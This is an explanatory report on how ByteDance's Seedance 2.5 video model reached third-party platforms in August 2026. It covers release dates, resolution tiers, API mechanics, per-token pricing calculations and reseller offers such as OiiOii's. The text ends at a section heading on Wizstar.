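# How Seedance 2.5 reached users through other companies' platforms in August 2026

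## The model, its release dates and the ways to get access

Seedance 2.5 is a video generation model from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Users describe a scene in words, optionally add pictures, video or sound for reference, and get a short video with a soundtrack. ByteDance released the model in its own apps on 31 July 2026. On 7 August it opened an API, which lets other companies pay to use the model from their own software. Within days, video websites and developer platforms outside China were selling access to it to their own customers.

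### What the model does

Seedance 2.5 can generate up to 30 seconds of video in one pass, compared with 15 for Seedance 2.0, which came out in February. It generates picture and sound in the same pass. *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), the launch announcement from ByteDance's research team, ByteDance Seed, presents the new length mainly as a gain for storytelling. One of the sample clips follows a singer in a single take from her dressing room, down a backstage corridor and out in front of an arena crowd.

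Users can also extend a finished clip, but ByteDance has given different figures for how far. In its announcement, it promised "multiple rounds" of extension and videos of several minutes, while the product page, ByteDance Seed's *Seedance 2.5*, mentions two extensions. In a press release of 3 August, Dreamina (2026), ByteDance's creative website for users outside China, advertised a Long Video Mode of up to three minutes. A 30-second clip with two 30-second extensions would last only 90 seconds, so the mode presumably does more than extend a clip twice.

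The model accepts up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips at once as reference material. Seedance 2.0 accepted up to nine images, three videos and three audio clips, with a maximum of 12 files in total. Photographs of a character or product help keep its appearance the same from shot to shot, and a reference video can supply a camera movement. Users can also supply a "white model", a plain 3D scene without colour or texture, to control the staging. Cloudflare, an American internet company that lists the model in its developer catalog, caps the reference videos at 30 seconds in total, so ten clips can average at most three seconds each.

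Editing is the other main addition. On Dreamina, a user picks a moment in the video, marks the area that is wrong, and types an instruction or uploads a picture of what should be there. If a product has the wrong colour in one scene, the user can fix that scene and leave the rest alone. With most earlier tools, users usually regenerated the whole clip, which could spoil the parts that had come out well.

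Visual quality is harder to verify than clip length. ByteDance bases its claims of smoother motion and more natural skin on clips it chose itself. For length, *Seedance 2.5 Is Live* (APIYI, 2026), a notice from a company that resells access, gives the price of a 30-second clip as measured in the company's own tests. That length was unusual at launch, when Google's Gemini Omni Flash was limited to about 10 seconds, according to Kobsik's *ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 generates 30-second video clips with built-in audio* (2026).

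### ByteDance's units and brands

ByteDance offers Seedance 2.5 under a confusing number of names. Seed is the research team that develops the model. Most of the other names belong to paired outlets, one for China and one for the rest of the world.

| | In China | Outside China |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud business, which sells the model to companies | Volcano Engine (model service: Ark) | BytePlus (model service: ModelArk) |
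| Website and app for making images and video | Jimeng | Dreamina |
| Video editor | Jianying | CapCut |

Doubao is ByteDance's AI assistant in China, and its professional edition, Doubao Pro, includes Seedance 2.5. ByteDance also uses the Doubao name for a family of models, so developers request Seedance 2.5 as "doubao-seedance-2-5-260628". Dreamina and CapCut call the same model "Dreamina Seedance 2.5". Volcano Engine is often called Volcengine in English.

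People can make videos with Seedance 2.5 by subscribing to Dreamina or CapCut where the model is available. Companies that want to build it into their own products can get access through either of the two cloud businesses, and this second route opened in August.

### From the June preview to the August API

ByteDance first showed Seedance 2.5 on 23 June at Volcano Engine's FORCE conference in Beijing. According to a Chinese business newspaper report, *字节Seedance 2.5预计七月初正式上线* (李, 2026), Volcano Engine's president, Tan Dai, announced that companies around the world were already testing the model and that it would launch in early July.

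Seedance 2.5 did not launch in early July. On 2 July the news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *Seedance 2.5预计6日上线体验中心，一周后开放API* that a trial version was expected on 6 July and the API a week after that. A week later, 凤凰网 (2026) gave 16 July as the new API date in *Seedance 2.5将于7月16开放API*, with access 48 hours earlier for customers who had committed to spend at least 90 million yuan. Both reports came from AI普瑞斯, a Chinese outlet that publishes advance news about AI products, and both were wrong.

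The fullest account of the delay is Atlas Cloud's *Seedance 2.5 Slipped Twice in Ten Days* (2026). Atlas Cloud sells access to Seedance and drew much of its timeline from social media posts, so the account calls for some caution. According to Atlas Cloud, ByteDance called off a launch by email on 9 July without giving a reason or a new date. Two more target dates, 14 and 20 July, passed without a launch, though ByteDance had never announced either. Users guessed that copyright trouble or a shortage of computing power had caused the delay, but ByteDance confirmed neither.

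The model's identifier ends in 260628, which may be a date, since earlier Seedance identifiers also end in what look like dates (such as 251215 for Seedance 1.5 Pro). If so, ByteDance had finalized this version by 28 June 2026, and training probably did not cause the launch delay in July.

Seedance 2.5 launched on 31 July in Jimeng and Doubao Pro, with API access "coming soon". Availability abroad was patchier than ByteDance's publicity suggested. The press release of 3 August described a worldwide launch that had begun on Dreamina on 31 July. But Dreamina (2026) promised only, in a notice dated 31 July, that the rollout would start "in the coming week" for subscribers over 16 in Europe, Asia, the Middle East and South America. The United States is not listed, although the same notice includes it for a new image model. CapCut's *Giving creators more control with Dreamina Seedance 2.5* (2026)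 has the same terms, so neither app had promised US users access in the first days of August.

The API followed a week later, as the Chinese technology site DoNews had predicted on 30 July on its topic page *Seedance2.5*. The same item named Pika, a video company outside China, among the overseas platforms that would get the model at the same time as Jimeng. On 6 August, CapCut's *Seedance 2.5 API* (2026) still listed the API as "coming soon" through BytePlus. Shortly after 10 a.m. the next day, 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *消息称Seedance 2.5将于今日下午两点开放API公测* that public testing would open at 2 p.m. Beijing time. The tip again came from AI普瑞斯, and this time it was right. At 2:14 p.m., the business outlet 第一财经 (2026) carried Volcano Engine's announcement in *火山引擎上线Seedance 2.5 API服务*. ByteDance had already published its prices.

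Volcano Engine's announcement was about its own service in China. Vercel, an American company that routes developers' requests to many companies' models, also gives 7 August as the release date, so access outside China seems to have opened the same day.

The "August release" of Seedance 2.5 therefore refers to the API, which let other companies build on the model from 7 August. The model had already been out for a week.

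### Resolution, from 720p to 4K

Seedance 2.5 gained higher resolutions in stages, and some early coverage reported far higher resolutions than the API offered in August. Resolution is the size of each frame in pixels, so a widescreen frame at 720p measures 1,280 by 720. A 1080p frame has 2.25 times as many pixels as a 720p frame, and a 4K frame has nine times as many.

In June, both Caixin's *ByteDance Targets July Launch of Upgraded AI Video Model* (2026) and The Next Web's *ByteDance unveils Seedance 2.5, a 30-second native 4K AI video model* reported that Seedance 2.5 had native 4K, meaning that it generates frames at that size instead of enlarging smaller ones. Both articles probably combined two separate announcements. According to 李, Volcano Engine announced native 4K as an upgrade to the older Seedance 2.0 at the same event where it presented Seedance 2.5. The Decoder's *ByteDance's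 Seedance 2.5 breaks the 30-second barrier for AI video generation* also linked the 4K news to Seedance 2.0.

The API offered much less when it opened. rgb.ir, a reference site that checked ByteDance's API documentation in the following week, found that developers could choose only 480p or 720p, while Seedance 2.0 went up to 4K. AdGreetz, which added the model to its product in mid-August and referred customers to BytePlus's documentation, listed the same two options, as does Cloudflare's catalog. Meanwhile, CapCut was advertising "native 30-second 4K generation" in its *Seedance 2.5 for Designer*, although the API had no 4K setting.

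A 1080p option arrived within three weeks. Magnific, another platform that sells the model, had it by 25 August. APIYI ran 19 tests on 28 August and found 480p, 720p and 1080p options but no 4K. Its tests used the version with the June date in its name, so ByteDance seems to have added 1080p without training a new model.

Some resellers sold "4K" before ByteDance did. By September, the reseller Muapi listed a 4K option on its model page, *Seedance 2.5*, and stated that it enlarged the picture from 720p. Its cheaper 1080p option was native, so customers who paid more for 4K got a video made from a lower-resolution picture.

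Native 4K came on 23 October as a separate model, Seedance 2.5 4K, with extra training on facial expressions, small movements and fine detail. 第一财经 reported in *火山引擎发布Seedance 2.5 4K* (2026) that only some corporate customers could try it at first, and EconoTimes' *ByteDance Gives 20 Global Studios and Directors Access to Seedance 2.5 4K* (2026) put the number of studios and directors at 20. The model has a draft mode that lets users try out shots at 480p, where mistakes cost less, and generate the 4K version once the draft looks right. 凤凰网 reported in *火山引擎：Seedance 2.5 4K，API全面开放* (2026) that Volcano Engine opened the model's API to all customers on 16 November. The platforms that took up Seedance 2.5 on 7 August, then, were selling video at 720p or below.

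### What happens when someone uses the model on another company's site

Suppose someone asks a studio, a website where people make videos without writing code, for a five-second clip of a golden retriever running through sunflowers. Cloudflare uses the same clip in its sample request. The studio charges the customer, usually in credits bought in advance, and its server then sends a short request to ByteDance's cloud. The request needs only the model's name, the description, the length and the resolution, plus any reference pictures the customer uploaded, or links to them.

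The studio's server signs the message with the studio's key, a kind of password that identifies the account to bill. The customer doesn't need a ByteDance account and may never see ByteDance's name.

Generating a video takes too long for an immediate reply, so ByteDance's cloud first returns a task number. Volcengine's *video_generation (Doubao-Seedance-1.x series)* describes the rest of the process for an older generation of the model. The studio's server checks the task at intervals and gets a status of queued, running, succeeded, failed, cancelled or expired. In the sample reply for a six-second clip at 1080p, the last update comes 93 seconds after the task starts. Once the task succeeds, the reply contains a link to the video and the number of video tokens, the units in which ByteDance bills. ByteDance deletes the file after 24 hours, so a studio has to copy videos to its own storage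 if it wants customers to be able to find them later. Apiframe, a reseller, keeps them for 90 days.

The procedure seems to have changed little since that older generation. APIYI found that a request for Seedance 2.5 has the same form as one for 2.0, and Vercel's service likewise keeps checking until the video is ready. A platform that already offered Seedance 2.0 could, by APIYI's account, switch by changing the model's name in its requests. This largely explains how platforms could sell the new model within days.

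Doing only that could raise the cost. If a request leaves out the length, Seedance 2.0 makes a five-second video, but Seedance 2.5 sets the length automatically. In APIYI's test it made a ten-second video, which doubled the cost.

A studio can buy from a reseller or a gateway (a service that gives developers many companies' models through one account and one bill) instead of dealing with ByteDance directly. CometAPI, for example, offered an earlier Seedance model through its own web address and key, but kept ByteDance's procedure of creating a task and then checking on it. The request goes from the studio to the reseller to ByteDance, the result returns the same way, and each company along the way can add its own charge.

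ByteDance's model generates the video no matter how many companies stand between it and the user. To run the model on its own machines, a company would need the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, and ByteDance has not released them. Apiframe's *Seedance API* lists the restrictions for developers: "Closed model. No weights, fine-tuning, or local inference." ByteDance also did not disclose the architecture, size or training data of Seedance 2.0, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

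A platform therefore cannot retrain Seedance 2.5 or keep offering it if ByteDance cuts off access. It must also follow ByteDance's content rules. Cloudflare's catalog entry includes a setting that first sends pictures of computer-made characters through a ByteDance library of trusted avatars, because face or deepfake detection might otherwise block them.

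## ByteDance's price list and what a clip costs

ByteDance charges companies for Seedance 2.5 by the video token, a unit it calculates from a video's frame size, frame rate and length. When the API opened on 7 August, the list price in China was 70 yuan per million tokens, or 42 yuan if the request included existing video. Outside China, BytePlus charged $10.70 and $6.40 for the same two types of request. At the higher rate, a five-second clip at 720p cost $1.16 and a 30-second clip cost $6.93. The rates were about 50% higher than those for Seedance 2.0.

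### List prices in China and abroad

Companies could work out their costs several days before the API opened. DoNews reported on 30 July that ByteDance would publish prices the next day. By 2 August, Leadde's *How Much Is Seedance 2.5?* (2026), a guide from a video software company, listed both yuan rates. It also gave Volcano Engine's example prices of 3.36 yuan at 480p and 7.56 yuan at 720p for a five-second clip. 凤凰网 reported the same rates on the morning of 7 August.

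CometAPI quotes the dollar prices from BytePlus, and the rates of two other resellers support them. Pika charges $11.235 and $6.72, which are exactly 5% above $10.70 and $6.40. Taking 5% off the rates in Segmind's *Seedance 2.5 Pricing*, such as $11.263141, gives the same two BytePlus prices. The main rate seems to have held through the autumn, since a Taiwanese news report from mid-November still listed it at $10.70 (葉, 2026, *字節跳動開放平價影片模型 API 生成成本大砍逾三成*).

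Customers outside China may have paid slightly more than customers in China. CnTechPost's *ByteDance opens Seedance 2.0 API globally as OpenAI retreats* (2026) used an exchange rate of 6.8170 yuan to the dollar in mid-April. At that rate, 70 yuan was worth $10.27, so BytePlus's price was about 4% higher. The April rate is only a rough guide to August, and the two prices would have been equal if the yuan had strengthened to 6.54 per dollar by then.

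Large customers may pay less than the list price. On AWS Marketplace, Amazon's software store, BytePlus sells the older model through private offers, in which the buyer commits to a volume and negotiates a price. The public price in the store's listing, *Dreamina Seedance 2.0*, is one cent a month, evidently a placeholder. A reseller with a similar deal for Seedance 2.5 could charge ByteDance's list price and still make a profit.

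### How to calculate the price of a clip

For a request without video input, the number of tokens is:

width × height × frame rate × seconds ÷ 1,024

A widescreen frame at 720p has 1,280 × 720 pixels, or 921,600. Seedance 2.5 produces 24 frames a second, so one second of video contains about 22.1 million pixels. Dividing by 1,024 gives 21,600 tokens. A five-second clip therefore uses 108,000 tokens and costs $1.156 at $10.70 per million tokens, or about $0.23 a second.

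One token thus corresponds to 1,024 pixels of a single frame, the area of a square 32 pixels wide. The formula gives these prices for clips made without video input:

| Clip | Video tokens | BytePlus | Volcano Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds, 480p | about 48,000 | $0.51 | 3.36 yuan |
| 30 seconds, 480p | about 288,000 | $3.08 | 20.18 yuan |
| 5 seconds, 720p | 108,000 | $1.16 | 7.56 yuan |
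| 30 seconds, 720p | 648,000 | $6.93 | 45.36 yuan |

Actual bills are about a cent higher, because ByteDance seems to count one extra frame per clip. APIYI's *Seedance 2.5 moves to its own SeeDance25 group* (2026) gives measured charges for several clips. Its charge for five seconds at 720p, divided by its rate, is almost 108,900 tokens. That matches 121 frames, while five seconds at 24 frames a second is 120. Segmind describes the same rule.

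Sound costs nothing extra, according to Segmind, and written descriptions and reference pictures add almost nothing to the price. The shape of the frame makes little difference, since a vertical clip has the same number of pixels as a widescreen one. Resolution matters much more, because a second at 720p costs about 2.25 times as much as a second at 480p, so it makes sense to try out an idea at 480p first.

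ByteDance charges the same for one 30-second clip as for six five-second clips, even though the longer clip is the new model's main attraction. But a long clip puts more money at risk. If an actor's face changes in the 28th second, the customer has spent $6.93 on a video that needs repair, whereas a fault in a five-second clip would spoil only $1.16 worth of footage.

The customer also pays for disappointing results. BytePlus charges only for videos that the model generates successfully, but a video with a misspelled logo still counts as a success. In an example from CometAPI, 70 of 100 five-second clips are good enough to use, so each usable clip costs about $1.65.

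At $0.23 a second, Seedance 2.5's price fell between those of the cheapest and most expensive models on the market. Leadde lists Google's Veo 3.1 at $0.40 a second with sound and its faster version at $0.10. CometAPI, which sells several models, charged $0.10 a second at 720p for Wan 3.0 and $0.12 for Vidu Q3, both also Chinese. These prices don't account for how many attempts each model needs to produce a usable clip, which could easily affect the final cost more than the differences in price per second.

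### Why adding a video rarely saves money

The rate for requests with video input is 40% lower, but ByteDance also bills for the input video, so editing costs more than the lower rate suggests. Atlas Cloud's *Seedance 2.5 API Pricing Compared* explains that the usual formula is applied to the combined length of the input and output.

If a customer supplies 30 seconds of reference video for a five-second clip at 720p, ByteDance bills for all 35 seconds, or 756,000 tokens. At $6.40 per million tokens, the clip costs $4.84, more than four times the price of the same clip made from a written description.

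That is also the highest price BytePlus publishes for a five-second clip at 720p with video input. The lowest is $1.244, which according to Atlas Cloud covers inputs of two to four seconds. If BytePlus charged only for the combined length of input and output, a clip with two seconds of input would cost $0.97.

A minimum charge accounts for the difference. In Segmind's version of the rule, the input counts as at least two-thirds of the output's length, rounded up to a whole second. For a five-second output, that is 3.33 seconds, which rounds up to four. ByteDance therefore bills at least nine seconds, which cost exactly $1.244 at 720p.

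ByteDance probably chose two-thirds deliberately. With that minimum, it bills a request that includes video for at least five-thirds of the output's length, and five-thirds of 42 yuan is 70 yuan, the rate without video input. In yuan, the minimum therefore cancels the lower rate exactly. Without it, a customer could attach a two-second video to every request just to get the lower rate. In dollars, a 30-second clip with a short reference video costs $6.91, two cents less than one without.

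Longer inputs cost more. If someone submits a finished 30-second clip for correction and gets the whole clip back, ByteDance bills 60 seconds, or $8.29 at 720p. Generating a new clip would cost $6.93, but editing can still be worth the extra money if most of the original came out well.

Customers can reduce the bill by shortening their reference videos. Lowering the videos' resolution doesn't help because, according to Segmind, each second of input is billed at the output's resolution.

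### The increase over Seedance 2.0

CnTechPost's *ByteDance announces API pricing for AI video model Seedance 2.0* gives the older model's rates in China as 46 yuan per million tokens, or 28 yuan with video input. Seedance 2.5's rates were therefore 52% and 50% higher, respectively. The price of a second of 720p video rose from about 1 yuan to about 1.5 yuan.

Customers abroad faced nearly the same increase. Pika's rates for Seedance 2.0, less 5%, come to $7.00 and $4.30. The rates in Segmind's *Seedance 2.0 Pricing* work out to the same figures, so these are very likely BytePlus's list prices. The Seedance 2.5 rates of $10.70 and $6.40 are 53% and 49% higher. Some dollar prices in news reports about Seedance 2.0 are only conversions from yuan. TechNode, for example, converts the 46 yuan to $6.40, which is coincidentally BytePlus's later rate for Seedance 2.5 with video input.

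The token formula does not depend on the model's quality or how much computing it needs, so a clip of the same frame size and length uses the same number of tokens on either model. Seedance 2.5's higher rate per token therefore raises the price of a clip proportionally. APIYI at first sold the two models at almost the same price, then raised its price for Seedance 2.5 by 50% on 30 August to reflect the difference in Volcano Engine's rates.

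Customers who didn't need the new features could stay with Seedance 2.0. APIYI itself recommended the older model to customers who wanted only 1080p.

### What higher resolutions cost

Video at 1080p uses more tokens than at 720p, and each token costs more. Taking 5% off Segmind's rates suggests a BytePlus list price of $11.70 per million tokens, or $7.00 with video input. At the $11.70 rate, a second of 1080p video, which uses 48,600 tokens, would cost $0.57, about two and a half times as much as at 720p. A 30-second clip would cost $17.06.

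Until 16 September, Pika sold 1080p video at a discount in a promotion with BytePlus, charging $9.36 per million tokens, or $5.60 with video input. Both prices were exactly 20% below the presumed list prices, so BytePlus was probably paying for much of the discount.

The price of Seedance 2.5 4K is less clear. 凤凰网's report on Volcano Engine's 16 November announcement of the API included no rate. In October, a film studio trying the model told 钛媒体, a Chinese business and technology news site, that the price was lower than it had expected.

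On Seedance 2.0, ByteDance charges less per token for 4K than for 720p. Pika's and Segmind's rates both imply a list price of $4.00 per million tokens at 4K, compared with $7.00 at 720p. A second of 4K has nine times the pixels but costs only about five times as much. If the same reduction applied to Seedance 2.5, a second of 4K would cost about $1.19 and a 30-second clip about $36. Without the reduction, the clip would cost about $62. By these estimates, a studio can save a lot by using the model's 480p drafts, which have about a twentieth of the pixels of 4K.

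### Price rise or separate tiers?

Volcano Engine opened the Seedance 2.5 API and, on the same day, started a one-month discount on Seedance 2.0 mini and Seedance 2.0 fast, two cheaper versions of the older model. The discount ran until 7 September. It cut the price of mini at 720p to as little as 0.2 yuan a second, according to 凤凰网's *字节Seedance 2.5视频模型API上线，原生支持30秒视频直出* (2026).

Mini cost about 0.5 yuan a second when ByteDance introduced it in June, according to 钛媒体's *火山引擎发布Seedance 2.0 mini，API将于近期上线*. A price of 0.2 yuan would therefore be a discount of about 60%, or less if it applied only to requests with video input, which already had a lower rate. The offer may have been limited to China, since Pika's price list from before 16 September shows the 1080p promotion but no discount on mini or fast.

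The discount did little for the customers who faced the higher price, though its timing makes it look like a way to soften the rise. 凤凰网 mentions no discount on the standard Seedance 2.0, which many of them would have been using. Mini and fast were no substitute for Seedance 2.5 either, because all the Seedance 2.0 models are limited to 15-second clips.

The full price list looks more like a set of tiers for different buyers. Pika's rates, less 5%, suggest these list prices outside China:

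| Model | Per million tokens | With video input | One second at 720p, without video input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 mini | $3.50 | $2.10 | $0.08 |
| Seedance 2.0 fast | $5.60 | $3.30 | $0.12 |
| Seedance 2.0 | $7.00 | $4.30 | $0.15 |
| Seedance 2.5 | $10.70 | $6.40 | $0.23 |

Almost two months before the Seedance 2.5 API opened, Volcano Engine had introduced mini for work that needs many videos, such as online shop listings and bulk advertising. A seller with 5,000 products has little use for a 30-second tracking shot. The August discount widened the price gap between the two models. In China, Seedance 2.5 normally cost three times as much per second as mini, but it cost more than seven times as much as mini at mini's lowest promotional price.

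In November, ByteDance added Seedance 2.5 Flash, a faster and more limited version of Seedance 2.5. 葉 reports that it costs $7 per million tokens, and 0.99 yuan a second in China, or about 46 yuan per million tokens. Seedance 2.0 costs the same in both currencies. Flash can still make 30-second clips, and ByteDance claims that it follows instructions better and produces smoother movement than Seedance 2.0. But its maximum resolution is 720p, and it accepts at most 20 reference files, compared with 50 for the full model.

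Separate tiers are the more convincing explanation because ByteDance later offered Flash, a version of the new model, at the old price. But Flash arrived three months after the API opened. In August, a company that wanted Seedance clips longer than 15 seconds could use only one model, at a rate about 50% above the old price.

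## OiiOii AI: an animation service built on the model

OiiOii AI is a website that turns a written idea into a short animated film. It offers more than 30 AI models, and it added Seedance 2.5 on 7 August 2026, the day the API opened. The company advertised video from $0.06 a second. ByteDance's list price for Seedance 2.5 was about $0.10 a second at 480p, the lowest resolution, so OiiOii seemed to be selling the model for less than it cost to buy.

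### The company and its founder

According to OiiOii AI's launch announcement (2026), a founder known as Naonao started the company in July 2025. She had earlier led CapCut and the Douyin and TikTok effects business at ByteDance, and then a large animation business at Bilibili, a Chinese video site. 刘, in *对话OiiOii国内业务负责人周爽*, also lists a product job at WeChat, a start-up of her own and an AI anime community at StepFun, a Chinese AI developer. That article, an interview with Zhou Shuang, who runs OiiOii's business in China, is the most informative coverage of the company.

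OiiOii began a closed test in November 2025, mainly using Sora, OpenAI's video model. Generation was cheap at the time, and most users were individuals making animations for fun or for social media. The queue for access reached 100,000 people, and some invitation codes sold at a markup on second-hand sites. But the company said the test had only 100 places, so the queue is poor evidence of how many people would pay.

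The service launched officially in April 2026. Zhou told 刘 that by then video cost noticeably more to generate and demand from hobbyists had weakened. Producers of short animated dramas became more important. They and people who run animation accounts on social media now make up most of the business.

OiiOii launched in the United States on 28 July and is expanding in Japan and Taiwan. It also has a tool for Chinese studios that want to sell abroad. A studio uploads a finished episode, and the software breaks it into shots, characters, settings and dialogue. It then changes the characters' appearance, the scenery, the language and the voices to suit another country. One upload can produce several foreign versions at once.

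Although Naonao spent years at ByteDance, there is no good evidence that OiiOii gets the model on special terms. None of OiiOii's three press releases from late July and early August mentions an investment, a partnership or a discount from ByteDance. Her background isn't unusual either. Zhang Qizhi, who used to run CapCut's business in China, founded a design company that raised almost 100 million yuan, according to 钛媒体's *AI设计Agent Team平台OJO完成近亿元天使轮融资*. Pandaily's *Former TikTok Creative Leaders Launch NemoVideo* (2025) reported that two former managers from TikTok's creative team started a video company, which competes more directly with OiiOii.

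OiiOii did not need special treatment to launch on 7 August either. Bidnex's *First to Integrate Seedance 2.5* (2026) announced the model the same day for two other products, AlgoVideo and AlgoMovie, and claimed they were the first to have it.

### From one sentence to a finished film

OiiOii divides the work of a film crew among seven software agents, programs that each handle one part of the job and pass the result on. In *0基础的AI创作者们，1个月手搓出12亿播放量神话*, 陈 (2026) lists them as an art director, a screenwriter, separate designers for characters, scenes and props, a storyboard artist and a sound designer.

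陈 tried the service by giving it only a visual style, 3D romance, and one sentence about someone who wakes up as a 70-year-old man and has to accompany his granddaughter to a talent show. The screenwriting agent wrote a script, and the character designer made portraits and drawings of the lead from three angles. The scene designer then created the settings, the storyboard agent planned seven shots, and the sound agent added electronic pop. The service took a few hours to produce a film of about 90 seconds.

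The agents also write the prompts that the video model receives. If a user asks for someone waking from a nightmare, the agents write a prompt for a medium shot from the side, in which the character sits up gasping and the camera moves forward to increase the tension. A creator known as 阿盐, who had trained as a civil engineer, told 每日人物 (*AI自媒体最好的时代来了，普通人也能赚走行业的热钱*, 2026) that he had struggled with such film terms for two months before he used OiiOii. He learned what the terms meant by comparing the software's prompts with the resulting shots.

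At the start of 2026, OiiOii kept some of these prompts hidden. Hobbyists liked having a single button, but professional customers wanted more control, so the company made all the prompts visible and editable. Users can also adjust the lighting and camera movement or edit part of a picture.

Keeping characters consistent is harder than writing a good prompt because a video model generates each clip separately, and a character's face can change between clips. OiiOii saves a "face ID" for each character, along with the scenes and props, and reuses them in later shots and episodes. The company hasn't explained exactly how this works, but it probably attaches the saved pictures to each request as references, since ByteDance doesn't let customers retrain Seedance 2.5. Seedance 2.5 accepts far more images than Seedance 2.0, which should help in scenes with several characters.

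The longer clips should also help. A 90-second film needs at least six clips from Seedance 2.0 but only three from Seedance 2.5, so it has fewer joins where a face or a room can change.

There is less evidence that the agents save as much work as OiiOii's supporters claim. 陈, 每日人物 and AI价值官's column *Seedance 2.5之后，AI视频战争换了战场* (2026) all compare the service with three people working for five days. The figure probably came from OiiOii, and all three articles are promotional in tone. 陈 and 每日人物 also report that videos in OiiOii's creator programme drew 1.2 billion views on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, in about a month. This shows that people watched films made with the service, but the most successful example, 阿盐's fantasy series, was already a hit in June, before Seedance 2.5 came out.

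### What "full capacity" could mean

OiiOii published its announcement at 11:55 a.m. UTC on 7 August, just under six hours after the API opened in Beijing. OiiOii promised "no waitlist, no invite code, and no queue", and contrasted this with "several platforms still limiting Seedance 2.5 rollout", without naming any. The features it listed for the model, such as 30-second clips and 50 reference files, match those in ByteDance Seed's announcement.

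The main selling point was "full capacity". OiiOii doesn't run Seedance 2.5 on its own computers, so the capacity is ByteDance's. The phrase may come from the Chinese 满血 (literally "full blood"), which companies use for the complete version of a model rather than a smaller or restricted one. If so, "full capacity" would mean that OiiOii's customers get all of the model's features. AI价值官 used the Chinese term the same day for Xiaoyunque, a video tool from ByteDance's CapCut team. OiiOii had already used "full capacity" for Seedance 2.0 in its US launch announcement on 28 July, which promised access "without queuing" (OiiOii AI, 2026).

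But the August announcement links the phrase to access, with no waitlist and no "capped early-access tier". OiiOii can keep that promise to its own customers by letting everyone use the model from the first day. It has less control after it sends a request to ByteDance, whose system can queue a task before starting it.

Buying in bulk would not necessarily solve this. A bulk deal with BytePlus secures a quantity of video at an agreed price. According to the AWS product listing, customers who use up their volume of Seedance 2.0 pay for further use as they go. The listing advises buyers to match the volume to their expected demand, but only to limit extra charges.

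Even without a queue, a run of Seedance 2.5 takes about 234 seconds, or nearly four minutes, according to Segmind, a reseller. Two days before Seedance 2.5 launched, OiiOii AI (2026) advertised a tool that could produce the first cut of a whole music video in about three minutes. At Segmind's speed, Seedance 2.5 couldn't finish even one clip in that time, so the music tool presumably relied on something faster.

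### Where the $0.06 could come from

In its launch announcement, OiiOii offered customers buying credits for Seedance 2.5 for the first time twice the usual amount, for a limited time. The company also stated that "generation across OiiOii starts at $0.06 per second", but didn't name a model or resolution for that price.

With BytePlus's list price at $0.103 a second for 480p, OiiOii would need a discount of about 42% just to break even at $0.06. Several other prices come closer:

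| Video | Price per second |
|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5, 480p | $0.10 |
| Seedance 2.5, 480p, rate with video input | $0.06 |
| Seedance 2.0, 480p | $0.07 |
| Seedance 2.0 fast, 480p | $0.05 |
| Seedance 2.0 mini, 480p | $0.03 |
| MiniMax H3, 768p, OiiOii's promotional price in China | $0.015 |

The Seedance prices are calculated from BytePlus's list prices per token and assume that all versions offer 480p. AI价值官 reports that OiiOii sold MiniMax H3, a video model from another Chinese company, for as little as 0.1 yuan a second during a promotion, or 0.2 yuan at the much higher resolution of 2K.

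The simplest explanation is that $0.06 was the price of a cheaper model on the same site. "Across OiiOii" suggests the whole range of models, and the announcement's subheading puts "plus" before the price, as if it were separate from the credit offer. At $0.06, OiiOii would make a margin of roughly 10% on Seedance 2.0 fast. MiniMax H3 would allow an even lower price, but the offer in China was temporary and may not have applied abroad.

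The doubled credits could also explain the $0.06 price. If a second of Seedance 2.5 normally cost $0.12 in credits, a first-time buyer would effectively pay $0.06. The normal price would then be about 17% above ByteDance's list price, which is plausible for a service that also supplies scripts and storyboards. The $0.06 price appears between two sentences about the credit offer, so many readers would have connected it with the offer.

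In that case OiiOii would lose about four cents on every second it sold to new customers, unless it had a discount from ByteDance. It could recover the loss from customers who stayed. A customer who bought the same amount each time, and used all of it, would have paid enough in total by the sixth purchase to cover ByteDance's list price.

Selling at a loss to attract customers would not be unusual. ByteDance did something similar on its own website, where Dreamina offered some US customers a first month for $0.29. ByteDance calculated that this offer cut the price of Seedance 2.5 to about $0.0068 a second at 720p, or 3% of the list price. ByteDance can afford such offers more easily than OiiOii, because it pays only for its own computing, while OiiOii has to pay ByteDance. Zhou told 刘 in late July that a price war had already begun, but that OiiOii didn't want to win users simply by spending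 money or cutting prices. That makes a permanent price below cost less likely, though it doesn't rule out a short launch offer.

A negotiated discount is possible, but 42% would be very large. Even Pika's temporary promotion with BytePlus took only 24% off its usual price for 1080p video. AI价值官 says LibTV, an OiiOii competitor, gets better rates for Seedance because it buys in bulk. The column attributes OiiOii's low prices to MiniMax H3 and mentions no such advantage for OiiOii with Seedance.

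The $0.06 figure might come from a misreading of ByteDance's price list. At 480p, the lower rate for requests with video input works out to $0.061 a second, but that figure excludes the charge for the input video.

The launch announcement doesn't give the price of a pack of Seedance 2.5 credits or the number of credits the model uses per second at each resolution. Those two figures from OiiOii's credit table would settle the question. On the wording alone, the best explanation is that the $0.06 refers to a cheaper model, so it shouldn't be taken as OiiOii's price for Seedance 2.5.

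### What customers paid for finished films

The trial by 陈 gives a better idea of what a film on OiiOii costs. It used 1,436 credits, worth about 144 yuan, or roughly $21 at the April exchange rate. That is $0.23 per second of finished film, almost four times the advertised minimum, and it included the script, pictures and music as well as the video.

陈 doesn't name the video model, but Seedance 2.0 seems more likely than Seedance 2.5. At Volcano Engine's list price, 90 seconds of 720p video from Seedance 2.5 cost 136 yuan, which would have left only 8 yuan for everything else. With Seedance 2.0, the video would have cost about 90 yuan. The seven shots also averaged 13 seconds, within the older model's 15-second limit.

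Films made for an audience cost much more. 阿盐 told 每日人物 that an episode of just over three minutes cost him 1,000 to 2,000 yuan, or roughly $0.80 to $1.60 a second. His 20-minute compilation cost more than 10,000 yuan and took a month. These costs probably include many rejected clips, since he repeatedly generated one shot of a god's cape without getting the movement he wanted.

The same article claims that OiiOii cuts the cost of a minute of video to an eighth of the previous several hundred yuan. A three-minute episode would then cost at most about 340 yuan, a third of 阿盐's lowest figure.

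## Wizstar and AI Inspo: studios that offer many video models

Wizstar and AI Inspo simply added Seedance 2.5 to a menu of models from competing companies, whereas OiiOii built a production process around its video models. Wizstar charged $0.99 for access to Seedance 2.5 and offered unlimited free use of MiniMax H3, a rival Chinese model. AI Inspo offered new users free credits.

### Wizstar's avatars and business customers

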